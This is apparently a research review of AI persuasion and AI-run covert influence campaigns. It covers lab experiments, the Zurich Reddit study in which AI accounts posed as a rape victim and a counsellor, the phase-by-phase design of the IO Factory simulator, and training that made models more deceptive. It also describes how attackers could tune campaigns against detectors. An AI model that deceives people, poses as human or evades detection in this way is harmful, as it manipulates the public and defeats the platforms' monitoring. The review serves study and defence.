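Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They narrowed the gap with the AI but didn't close it. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups.

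Most of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

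False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants rarely noticed them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied.

The length and speed result matters for influence operations because an account posing as a neighbour is obviously a machine if it answers within a second, in 300 words with half a dozen statistics. To pass as human, it would have to write shorter, slower replies and so lose most of AI's advantage over experts. The operator could still run any number of copies, each about as persuasive as a coached elite debater.

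Posing as a person might also make an AI less persuasive. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was a chatbot and others believed it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind. However, people may be less open to persuasion by a machine on a more contentious subject, such as immigration.

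Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that donations of less than a pound may be weak evidence of how people really give. That seems fair, although the canvassers were asking for the same small sums and raised far less.

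In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated their attitudes once more, a median of ten months after the conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

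In the other major experiment, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had voters talk to an AI that argued for one of the leading candidates. They recruited thousands of people before the 2024 US presidential election (roughly 2,300, according to Smithsonian Magazine) and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed candidate preferences several times as much as a typical political advert does. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* adds that the chatbot seemed to work best on people who initially opposed its candidate, and that facts worked better than talk about the candidate's personality.

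Some of those facts were wrong, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In a commentary published alongside the study, Vargiu and Nai warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" because they have more information about some subjects than others. Nature Asia (2025) also notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so its effect in a real campaign is unclear. The comparison with adverts also favours the chatbot, because it had the attention of people who had agreed to a conversation, whereas an advert has to interrupt people doing something else.

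### Single messages

Covert accounts mostly publish posts, comments and adverts rather than hold conversations. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, a 2025 *Science* article by an earlier AI Security Institute team, provides the best estimate of how much this reduces their persuasive effect. Simon (2026) summarises its results in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. More than 42,000 British participants discussed several hundred political issues with 19 models, and their attitudes moved by around 10 points on average. Conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than static messages, depending on the model, so a static message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

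Tailoring the replies to a participant's attitudes and demographics added little in that experiment. If personal details help so little even when the model has them, an operator would not gain much from a simulated audience that predicted individual differences better.

It is less clear whether AI writes more persuasive single messages than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, which yielded 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders. The average difference (Hedges' *g*) was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so AI and human persuaders were about equally effective on average. This comparison doesn't measure how much either of them changed people's minds.

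The individual results varied widely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, attributes most of the variation to the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation. The evidence for this is weak. When Hölbling and colleagues looked at format alone, they found no significant difference between conversations and single messages. A joint analysis of all three factors found a significant difference of about half a standard deviation in favour of conversations, but it estimated six numbers from 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn of overfitting. The same analysis implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The comparison in *Science* is better evidence because it tested both formats within one experiment.

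The average is also dated, because the search for studies ended in May 2025 and the newest model in them was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But even matching human writers would be useful to an operator who lacks fluent writers in the target language.

Fake accounts often claim to belong to the group they want to influence. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI messages are more persuasive when written as if by a member of the reader's own party. In the experiment, 4,955 American Democrats and Republicans read messages for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. GPT-4 wrote some messages using the language and beliefs of one party and others without a role. Professional political consultants wrote the rest.

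On average, messages in the voice of the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive than messages in the voice of the other party. The difference was 1.7 points for messages supporting a position and 0.6 points for messages opposing one. But a matching voice did better by 4.3 points when the message claimed that elections are rigged and by 3.7 points when it opposed vaccine mandates, and an influence operation might well want to spread either message.

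Even in those two cases, the matching voice had no reliable advantage over GPT-4 writing without a role. The likelier explanation is that the wrong party's voice puts readers off. If so, an operator would gain little from a partisan persona and could lose persuasiveness by choosing the wrong one.

The imitation was also weak. The messages never named a party, and readers correctly identified the model's partisanship only 46% of the time. A fake account can state its loyalties in its profile and back them up with months of posts, but this experiment did not test that.

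GPT-4 also did well against the consultants. When it was not assigned a role, it beat them by an average of 3.0 points when arguing for a position and 2.4 when arguing against one. It clearly outperformed them only on messages associated with the American right, and they performed about equally well on the others.

### Tests on real platforms

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran AI-written adverts on Meta's advertising system. Three models wrote 780 adverts for articles in *The Guardian*, some for a general audience and some for women, men, adults aged 18 to 24 or adults over 55. In a simple form of automated selection, GPT-4o scored the adverts for persuasiveness, relevance and faithfulness to the article, and the researchers ran the best-scoring ones for one travel article.

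Each British audience saw five versions: a picture with no text, a general text, and three personalised texts. One personalised text adapted the tone, another added themes meant to suit the group, and the third emphasised the parts of the article most likely to interest it. Personalisation did not consistently increase engagement, measured as likes, comments, shares and saves. Among women reached, 21% engaged with the general text and 25% to 27% with the personalised ones, but 26% engaged with the picture alone. Among older adults, 14% engaged with the text with an adapted tone, compared with 19% for the general text.

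People's opinions of the adverts did not match how the adverts performed on the platform. Men, women and young adults in a survey of 800 people all preferred the general text, but it did no better than the other versions. Older adults thought their peers would like the adapted tone best, but it was the only version that significantly reduced engagement in their group. This is a reason for caution about Liu and colleagues' pipeline for choosing drafts, because they also checked its choices against people's ratings.

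The wording had a clearer effect on who saw an advert. In a separate test, El Fraihi and colleagues left all the targeting options open, so Meta's system chose the audience. Men made up 63% of the people who saw the picture alone, but 54% of those who saw it with text in a tone meant for women. Two of the three texts personalised for older adults cut that group's share of the audience from 14% to 8%, so a campaign can tailor a message to a group and still have the platform show it to other people.

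The study covered only a harmless travel article on one company's platforms, and it measured engagement, which is a poor measure of persuasion. Meta's testing tool also doesn't fully randomise who sees each advert, because its algorithm still chooses which people within each group see it. The study is better evidence about how hard it is to reach an audience than about how hard it is to change its opinions.

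An experiment that became public in April 2025 produced a more alarming result. Researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to Linch, the accounts used GPT-4o and ranked at the 98th percentile of real users for changing people's minds. OpenAI's contractors had earlier rated arguments the same model wrote in the forum's style at around the 78th percentile.

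The forum's users had not agreed to take part and were misled about who was speaking. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a third as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Users were weighing invented personal testimony, some of it about sexual violence. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash.

Linch agrees that the experiment was unethical but finds it more realistic for that reason, because malicious campaigns will also lie. The experiment shows that a publicly available model could pass as a series of people and win arguments. However, its audience was far from typical, because these users had come to have their views challenged. The percentile ranks the accounts against other commenters but doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved or for how long. The accounts also combined arguments with invented life stories,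 so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Why the effects are hard to find in public life

Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and in known influence operations, and concludes that the laboratory results do not carry over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side. He argues that if the adverts had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

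The election result rules out only a very large effect. Republicans might have done even worse without the adverts. Polls miss by several points for many reasons, and they already include anyone an advert persuaded before the poll. Most importantly, the striking laboratory results come from conversations, whereas the campaign used AI to make adverts.

Tadepalli has better evidence on conversations, from a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who did stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If everyone who replied had moved by the full 13 points that the AI Security Institute measured, the average shift among all the voters texted would have been about 0.2 points, which no election poll could detect. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, reports that a similarly small share,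 73 of 8,000 people, were willing to talk politics with an AI.

Attention is therefore the best-supported explanation for the gap. Simon also considers it a bottleneck, though he thinks changing a view someone already holds is even harder than getting their attention. The cost estimates he cites fit this explanation. Including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This saving is useful, but much smaller than the low cost of generating text would suggest. Attention is less of a problem for posts in a feed, since people see them without agreeing to a conversation, but readers can scroll past, and a single message persuades less than a conversation does.

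Reach is a separate obstacle, and the Meta experiment shows that a sender may have little control over it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a piece of content varies far more than its persuasiveness per view. If so, an operator would usually gain more by doubling the audience than by improving the wording.

Losing six-sevenths of an effect over ten months matters a great deal to someone trying to change a country's attitude to an alliance, but much less to someone contacting voters in the last week before an election. Repeated conversations might also renew or strengthen the effect, which the follow-up could not show.

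Competing messages are the least tested of the explanations. In the AI Security Institute and *Nature* experiments, participants heard from only one persuader. In a national election, opponents reply and can use the same models, which should cancel out some of the effect. The Reddit accounts did well even though other users could argue alongside them. In a local planning dispute, a covert campaign might have no organised opponent.

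Tadepalli's argument from influence operations has a different weakness. He notes that the five operations in OpenAI's first report gained no traction with real audiences, but OpenAI could describe only the operations it had caught. To measure what a covert campaign achieved, researchers need to know which posts belonged to it, who saw them, and what those people would otherwise have believed. Researchers could study exposure to the Internet Research Agency's posts only because investigators had already identified its accounts.

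This reply justifies uncertainty about small or local effects, but it is not evidence that they exist. It is less convincing for large effects, because a campaign that shifted national opinion by several points would have to reach much of the public, probably more than once, which would be difficult to hide.

Linch weighs the same evidence and places current AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and holding attention. He gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, but allows that experiments may understate what models can do because researchers cannot ethically let them lie and manipulate. His estimate covers a much wider set of skills than a text conversation requires, so it is compatible with AI beating champion debaters in text conversations.

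Campaigns run openly could settle part of the dispute. A party could randomly choose which voters its chatbot texts, then compare turnout among everyone it texted, including those who ignored the message, with turnout among the rest. CVS ran a similar test of its vaccination reminders.

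## Simulations of whole influence campaigns

Experiments on single messages and conversations leave out most of what a covert campaign does, such as building up accounts, passing material between them and adjusting to the response. Researchers can't ethically test those parts on the public, as the backlash against the Zurich experiment on Reddit showed. Past campaigns are a poor substitute. Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* that nobody can rerun a real campaign with a different budget or defence.

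Some researchers run whole campaigns on simulated platforms. This shows how the parts of an automated campaign fit together, and defenders can use the simulations to rehearse. The simulations don't yet give usable estimates of how many people a campaign would persuade.

### Civilians, operators and a manager

The most complete example is *IO Factory*, published in August 2026. Three of its seven authors also co-wrote the *Science* article on AI swarms. Its simulator has three kinds of actor. Civilians are ordinary users, each with a personality, an account and a place in a network of followers. Operators receive private instructions and run the campaign's accounts, which look like any others. A manager, which never posts, reads reports on the campaign's progress and sends the operators guidance. A language model chooses the actions of all three.

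A campaign passes through ten phases. The operators study the population (reconnaissance), draft storylines (narrative design), set up their accounts (infrastructure) and begin to post (content production). They then relay the material through other accounts (laundering), join civilians' conversations (integration) and push for wider reach (amplification). During absorption, they step back while the material circulates. During adaptation, the manager reviews the results and can send the campaign back to an earlier phase. The run ends with evaluation. For every phase except the last, the software sets a minimum length and a condition for moving on.

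An operator's post can affect a civilian's belief only if the civilian encounters it in their feed or search results. The simulator then records an exposure and passes the post to a judge, which is another call to a language model. The judge compares the post with a written definition of the belief under study, such as trust in public institutions. It rates the post's relevance, stance and persuasiveness, and its own confidence. A fixed formula turns those ratings into a change in the civilian's belief, which may be zero.

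Rating each post's direction separately is a sensible precaution because, as *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) notes, a message that a language model writes for a campaign may not express the campaign's intended position.

### One exposure, step by step

Each civilian $i$ has a value between 0 and 10 for each belief $c$. An exposure $e$ changes it by

$$\Delta_{i,c,e} = \lambda_c\,u_i\,\tau_{i,s(e)}\,r_{i,e} \times d_{e,c}\,p_e\,\gamma_{e,c}$$

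Suppose a campaign is meant to lower trust in public institutions, and a civilian whose trust level is 6 sees a post accusing a town council of hiding its accounts. The values in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $p_e$ | Persuasiveness of the post, as rated by the judge | 0.6 |
| $\tau_{i,s(e)}$ | The civilian's trust in the source $s(e)$ of the post | 0.5 |
| $u_i$ | How readily this civilian changes their mind | 1 |
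| $r_{i,e}$ | Weight for repetition | 1 |
| $\lambda_c$ | How fast this belief changes in general | 0.2 |
| $d_{e,c}$ | Direction in which the post pushes the belief | −1 |
| $\gamma_{e,c}$ | The judge's confidence in its reading | 0.8 |

The product is −0.048, so the civilian's trust falls from 6 to 5.952. If a change would take a value below 0 or above 10, the simulator sets the value to that limit.

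The repetition weight shrinks each time the civilian sees the same post, until it reaches a floor. It equals $\max(\rho_{\min}, \rho^{n})$, where $n$ is the number of earlier exposures, $\rho$ is a decay factor and $\rho_{\min}$ is the floor. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\rho_{\min} = 0.1$, the second viewing lowers trust by 0.024, the third by 0.012, and the fifth and every later viewing by 0.0048.

Beliefs also drift when there is no campaign, because civilians read one another's posts. The simulator therefore runs each population twice, once with the operators and manager and once without. The directional lift for a pair of runs with random seed $s$ is

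$$L_{s,c} = q_c\left[\left(\bar{x}^{\text{active}}_{s,c,T} - \bar{x}^{\text{active}}_{s,c,0}\right) - \left(\bar{x}^{\text{baseline}}_{s,c,T} - \bar{x}^{\text{baseline}}_{s,c,0}\right)\right]$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the civilians' average value, 0 and $T$ mark the start and end of the run, and $q_c$ is 1 if the campaign aims to raise the belief and −1 if it aims to lower it. For example, if a campaign aims to lower trust, and average trust falls from 5.0 to 4.5 with the campaign and from 5.0 to 4.8 without it, the difference in movement is −0.3 and the lift is 0.3.

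### What the runs produced

The researchers tested two campaigns. One tried to raise support for eating insects and trust in Russia at the same time, and the other tried to lower trust in public institutions. Each campaign had 13 matched pairs of runs. Every run had 10,000 civilians, and the active runs added 1,000 operators, so the campaign controlled one account in eleven. All runs used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model.

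| Goal | Lift (0–10 scale) | Exposures that changed the belief | Civilians' posts on the topic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% | 42.6% |

All three beliefs moved in the intended direction, by between 1.3% and 3.4% of the scale. This took a lot of exposure. In the first campaign, the simulator processed about 495,000 exposures per run for each belief, or roughly 50 per civilian, including exposures to other civilians' posts. About half the civilians had some recorded interaction with an operator's content.

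Beliefs about insects and Russia changed mostly in the content production phase, while trust in institutions fell most during amplification. Civilians wrote nearly three times as often about Russia as about insects, yet the campaigns raised the two beliefs by almost the same amount, so counting posts on a topic would have been a poor guide to changes in belief. The campaign against institutions also pushed civilians' views further apart, with the measure of spread reaching 4.7, compared with 3.9 in the baseline runs.

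Another run had 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators. The paper presents this run as proof that the software works at that size and takes its measurements from the smaller runs.

### Why the lifts are not estimates of persuasion

The researchers chose the formula and its settings. Because $\lambda_c$ multiplies every step, doubling it would roughly double the lift, provided few civilians reached the ends of the scale and their behaviour otherwise stayed the same. The direction of the result was also close to guaranteed, because the formula moves beliefs towards the campaign's goal in response to relevant content that supports it, and the campaign added 1,000 accounts writing such content. All three lifts were statistically significant, which means only that the simulator would probably give similar results if it ran again.

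The formula also leaves out features of real persuasion. It has no term for forgetting, although most of the effect in the AI Security Institute's experiments faded within ten months. It doesn't include the civilian's current view either, so a given post moves a firm believer as far as a sceptic if their other settings match.

The judge is another weak point, since nobody compared its ratings with human ones. Gemma apparently both wrote and rated the posts, and a model may favour its own style. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) reports unreliable judging in an early stage of its own simulation. Two language models labelled the stances of simulated users and agreed on only 43.6% of the labels. They also disagreed about the direction of an intervention's effect, so the researchers refused to rank the interventions.

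*IO Factory* is careful about these limits. Its lead author, Olejnik, is bolder in the blog post *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, writing that AI systems "can now operate the whole information campaign". In one sense this is fair, because the researchers set the goal and constraints before each run and no human chose the individual actions after that. The *Science* article could cite no working example of a campaign that improves itself, and *IO Factory* provides one, at least inside a simulation.

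However, the manager receives reports on how far the civilians' beliefs have moved. A real operator doesn't get these reports, and the simulated campaign may depend on them to adapt.

### Asking the agents what they believe

Other simulators use a language model instead of a formula to update agents' views. Buitrago López and colleagues built a network of 1,000 agents. They gave a language model each agent's personality and everything the agent had read, and asked it for the agent's view of a claim before the campaign and at four points during it. They varied the share of campaign-controlled accounts from zero to 45%.

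When the campaign introduced a new story about immigration, it reached over 80% of ordinary agents only once it controlled 30% of the accounts. Without a campaign, agreement with the story fell over time. A small campaign mostly slowed the decline, and only a large one raised agreement. Boosting an already popular story had the widest reach, while replying to opponents' posts changed opinions most. These tactics can't be ranked in general because the researchers tested each on a different political topic.

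Dropping the formula removes one arbitrary choice, but the result then depends on how easily the model changes its answers. That is a serious problem if the agents are as easily swayed as the simulated Reddit users described earlier.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) examines this kind of movement more closely, in 4,400 runs with four models, 55 policy statements and five small networks of 18 to 42 accounts. In half the runs one agent argued for the statement, and in the other half a second agent argued against it. After each of ten rounds, every other agent chose among seven answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The researchers used the model's probabilities for all seven:

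$$b_i = \sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k\,\frac{k-1}{6}$$

On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), an agent that is equally likely to give the fifth or sixth answer scores 0.75.

A lone persuader usually won agents over. With GPT-4o, the most common outcome, in 53.4% of cases, was that the agent moved towards the persuader and ended on its side. When an opponent was present, most of GPT-4o's agents wavered, and average beliefs for all four models ended close to the model's opinion of the statement before the simulation. This fits the earlier point that competing messages should cancel out some of a persuader's effect. But the return to the model's own opinion also suggests that a simulated public may just reflect the views of the model behind it.

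In the contested runs, agents moved slightly towards whichever persuader's posts they saw. Over ten rounds, the associated shifts totalled between 0.16 and 0.32 on the 0-to-1 scale. Posts that reached an agent through a third party had a smaller association, up to about 0.05 in total for the opposing side. In the runs with one persuader, the number of posts an agent saw barely predicted its next move, so the link between exposure and belief is less general than the paper's title suggests. The researchers also didn't randomise which agents saw which posts.

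Agents seldom said that they had changed their minds. They announced a reversal in only 0.18% of their messages and a softening in 12.4%, although 94% of the messages used a persuasion technique that a persuader had used earlier. If people behave similarly, a platform that monitors only what users write would miss most changes of opinion. The study did not compare the agents with people, so it offers no evidence that people behave this way.

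Usman and Williamson used a simulation to test an assumption behind synthetic consensus, that a message persuades more when it comes from several accounts. In each trial, 12 agents discussed a question of platform policy for six rounds. Some trials had one hostile account and others had four, but every agent saw exactly one hostile post per round after the first round. Across four small models, four accounts moved opinion 0.057 points more than one account did, on a scale from −3 to 3 (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.125). In three larger models, the estimated difference was −0.040, also indistinguishable from zero.

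In this test, extra accounts had no reliable benefit unless they brought extra exposure. But it was a weak test of synthetic consensus, because no agent saw several hostile accounts agree in the same round.

### Training the writer on a simulated audience

The campaigns described so far use models without retraining them. For *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou retrained models on the messages that a simulated audience preferred. In a second method, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The table shows how the second method affected the two open-weight models, Qwen and Llama. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the original model.

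| Task | Model | Win rate with the simulated audience | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

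The flags are for misrepresentation in sales pitches and for disinformation in the other two tasks. In five of the six rows, the trained model was both more popular and more deceptive. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, "at least 78" deaths became 80.

The paper's abstract gives the increases in relative terms, which makes them sound larger. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, about three extra pitches in a thousand. Qwen's 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is substantial. The paper also defines disinformation narrowly. Its AI judge looked for numbers and other quantitative claims that weren't in the source, so it wasn't asked to catch an invented conspiracy without figures.

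The kind of deception depended on the simulated audience. The original personas were short biographies, and the two printed examples describe film characters, one of them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced these biographies with plain profiles of age, sex, education, income and location, populist language and misleading sales pitches still increased. But disinformation in election messages didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

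In the test on real people described earlier, Llama's sales pitches did almost exactly as well with human readers as in simulation. This is encouraging for the use of simulated audiences, but only 38 people took part, judging 49 products. El and Zou suggest that training on real people's reactions might produce less deception, since people can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims.

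### Rehearsing detection

Governments and non-governmental organisations already use artificial social networks to train staff against influence operations, according to *Simulating Online Behaviours and Threat Patterns for Training against Influence Operations* (Oliveri, Dey and Gadek, 2025). Schroeder and colleagues want to use them to test detection software as well. Defenders can't see how a real swarm makes decisions, so simulation may be the only reliable way to study its behaviour before it appears on a platform. A simulation also provides a complete list of the accounts that belong to the campaign, which real platforms almost never do.

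*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested how well a simulation can reproduce activity on Telegram. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels covering the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran, and built a simulated copy in which a language model played 100 of the channels. The simulation learned only from messages sent between March and May 2025. In a run covering the following three months, its daily volume of posts about the conflict had a correlation of 0.86 with the real volume. It also reacted to the outbreak of war in June without being told to, although its posts about the conflict roughly doubled on the first day while the real ones rose more than tenfold.

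The researchers then planted invented campaigns in the archive of real messages and in the simulated copy. In the real archive, a detector that looks for channels posting messages with similar meanings picked out every campaign that posted four times a day per channel. In the simulated copy, the same detector scored about 0.6 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To catch 80% of the campaign's channels, it would have had to flag more than half of the other channels.

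The simulated public was too uniform. By the detector's measure, its ordinary channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real channels did, so all of them looked coordinated. The campaign's channels also published more ordinary posts in the simulation, which made them harder to detect, but the researchers consider this the smaller cause. They expect other simulations run by language models to be too uniform as well. If so, a detector tuned in a simulation like *IO Factory*, where one model plays all 10,000 civilians, could perform very differently on a real platform.

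For now, planting invented campaigns in archived real messages gives safer evidence, because the background is genuine and nobody on the platform sees the posts. But nobody in an archive can respond to the campaign. In the simulated copy, ordinary channels that followed the campaign began to repeat its claims in their own words, and the detector then wrongly flagged some of these channels.

Simulation can also produce opponents that adapt. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) reports that detectors trained against a varied population of adaptive simulated operators recognise a wider range of campaigns than detectors trained against fixed ones. The advantage lasted when new simulated attackers tried to evade the detectors. Given what happened in the Telegram copy, it is uncertain whether the advantage would hold with a real public.

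### Attackers can use simulators too

An attacker with a copy of a detector could test a campaign against it in private and revise the campaign until the detector missed it. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to adapt this way, for example by training swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. The US Special Operations Command's wish list includes simulated societies for planning its own campaigns.

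Simulators probably help defenders more than attackers. An attacker can post a message and see how the public reacts, which an ethical researcher can't do. Platforms also hold the private data needed to make a simulation realistic. The belief scores would be of little use to an attacker, since they depend on an invented formula or an untested model. The software that plans a campaign and runs its accounts is a greater concern, because someone could try to connect it to a real platform.

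Training a message-writing model on a simulated audience already takes little computing power. Each of El and Zou's training runs took one or two hours on a single graphics processor. OpenAI's system rejected their attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election messages but allowed the sales and social media tasks, and they could use open-weight models for all three tasks without being blocked.

Researchers have made different decisions about what to publish.

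| Project | Released | Withheld or not published |
|---|---|---|
| *IO Factory* | Description of the design, phases and formulas | Code, data and the settings of the update formula |
| Antonakaki and Ioannidis | Analysis code, message identifiers, campaign labels and results | Campaign texts, simulated posts and the campaign generator, which researchers can request |
| Usman and Williamson | All code and 59,776 simulated posts, with votes and exposure records from the main experiment | No stated restrictions |
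| El and Zou | Simulation environments, with prompts printed in the paper | No stated restrictions |

Antonakaki and Ioannidis's approach seems the most sensible for work of this kind. It lets other researchers check the detection results without giving them a ready-made campaign, and every planted story was about an invented organisation or a vague rumour. Full release is easier to defend for Usman and Williamson's simulation, in which a dozen agents debate topics like chronological feeds.

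*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* acknowledges that mapping how influence spreads could help someone build more manipulative agents, but argues that its tools are for monitoring. *IO Factory* has no comparable discussion of misuse. Its code is private, which makes the system harder to copy but also prevents outside researchers from changing the update rate to see how much of the 0.336 lift remains.

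## What leaked documents and takedowns show

*IO Factory* completed the whole loop, but only with simulated civilians. No public evidence shows that a real covert operation has used a simulated audience to choose its messages. Real operators do use language models to write, translate, plan and manage staff, and some use them to profile the people they want to influence. In the cases that AI companies have exposed, the material that spread most widely usually did so through radio stations and news outlets that already had an audience.

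### The human-run baseline

The Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation is still the best benchmark, because researchers measured who saw its posts and looked for changes in opinions and turnout. 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, so the average user in that group saw about 230 times as much of it as the average user outside. When exposure is this concentrated, an operation can get many views even though most people see very little of its content.

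The study detected no effect on opinions or turnout, though it could have missed a small effect or one confined to a few people. But better wording alone would not have widened the agency's reach, because an AI-run operation with the same distribution would show its improved posts to the same 1% of users.

A *PNAS* study of Storm-1516, a Russian operation that spreads invented news stories, measures how much attention the operation got. Attention is easier to measure than belief, but people can pay attention to a story without believing it. Investigators usually have even less evidence about the effects of the AI-assisted operations below.

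### The GoLaxy papers

In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security, a link to 399 pages in Chinese. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, they appeared to be internal documents from GoLaxy, a little-known company in Beijing. Goldstein first read them by pasting passages into a language model. Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin, was sceptical at first and wanted more time with them. The two have since made the archive public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

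In the documents, GoLaxy calls itself a private enterprise that serves China's national security. Benson found that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had founded the company and that it employed nearly 1,000 people. Benson also found claims in the papers of ties to military and civilian intelligence. GoLaxy's main product for this purpose is the "Smart Propaganda System". According to a podcast summary by Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the system collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. These are fake accounts that talk to people and adjust to their replies.

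The evidence is strongest for the profiling step. The Record reports dossiers on 2,000 American public figures, at least 117 Republican members of Congress and thousands of right-wing influencers. The papers include names and photographs. The dossiers don't show that anyone used the information, and The Record's account includes no message that a GoLaxy persona sent to any of these Americans.

Lawfare's summary refers to operations aimed at Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024, and The Record describes the personas as already at work in both places. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) is more cautious, writing that GoLaxy "seems to be using generative AI" to build operations there. Caution is sensible because these claims rest on the company's own documents, and The Record names no account that a platform traced to GoLaxy.

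An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) links GoLaxy's public platform to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, a year after Taiwan's election, so GoLaxy can't have used it in its Hong Kong or Taiwan operations. It may have used older software, but then those operations are poor evidence of what its current system can do.

GoLaxy denied everything when *The New York Times* asked for comment, and it didn't answer The Record's request for more detail. While the *Times* was making enquiries, Goldstein saw parts of the company's website disappear, including a section on its relationships with government. The deletions suggest that GoLaxy wanted to hide those relationships. They are little evidence of whether the software works, and a company that sells to security agencies has good reason to exaggerate in its presentations.

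Public descriptions of the GoLaxy papers don't mention a simulated audience. The personas, which The Record calls "digital doubles", differ from the digital twins discussed earlier. A digital twin imitates the target, whereas a GoLaxy persona imitates a plausible stranger and talks to the real target. If the persona adapts as the papers claim, it learns from the target's live replies and doesn't need to predict them.

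### The Special Operations Command's request

The missing step appears in the US Special Operations Command's wish list, described earlier. It asks for replicas of people and societies, which would be a simulated audience in the full sense. It also asks for software to scrape posts and write replies, so the command evidently wants most of the loop. Digital twins have a poor record, so replicas of individuals may not be accurate enough to help.

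In its papers, the Chinese company GoLaxy claims to have a working system, but the public descriptions don't mention a step for predicting reactions. The American command lists predicting reactions as something it wants to do, and doesn't claim to have a working system. Neither the papers nor the list shows that a campaign persuaded anyone.

### The scale that investigators use

AI companies can see what operators typed, so their reports are better evidence about the message-testing loop than a sales presentation is. The companies rate each operation's reach on the Brookings Institution's six-category Breakout Scale.

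| Category | How far the operation spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into mainstream media |
| 5 | Amplification by prominent people |
| 6 | A policy response, another concrete action or a call for violence |

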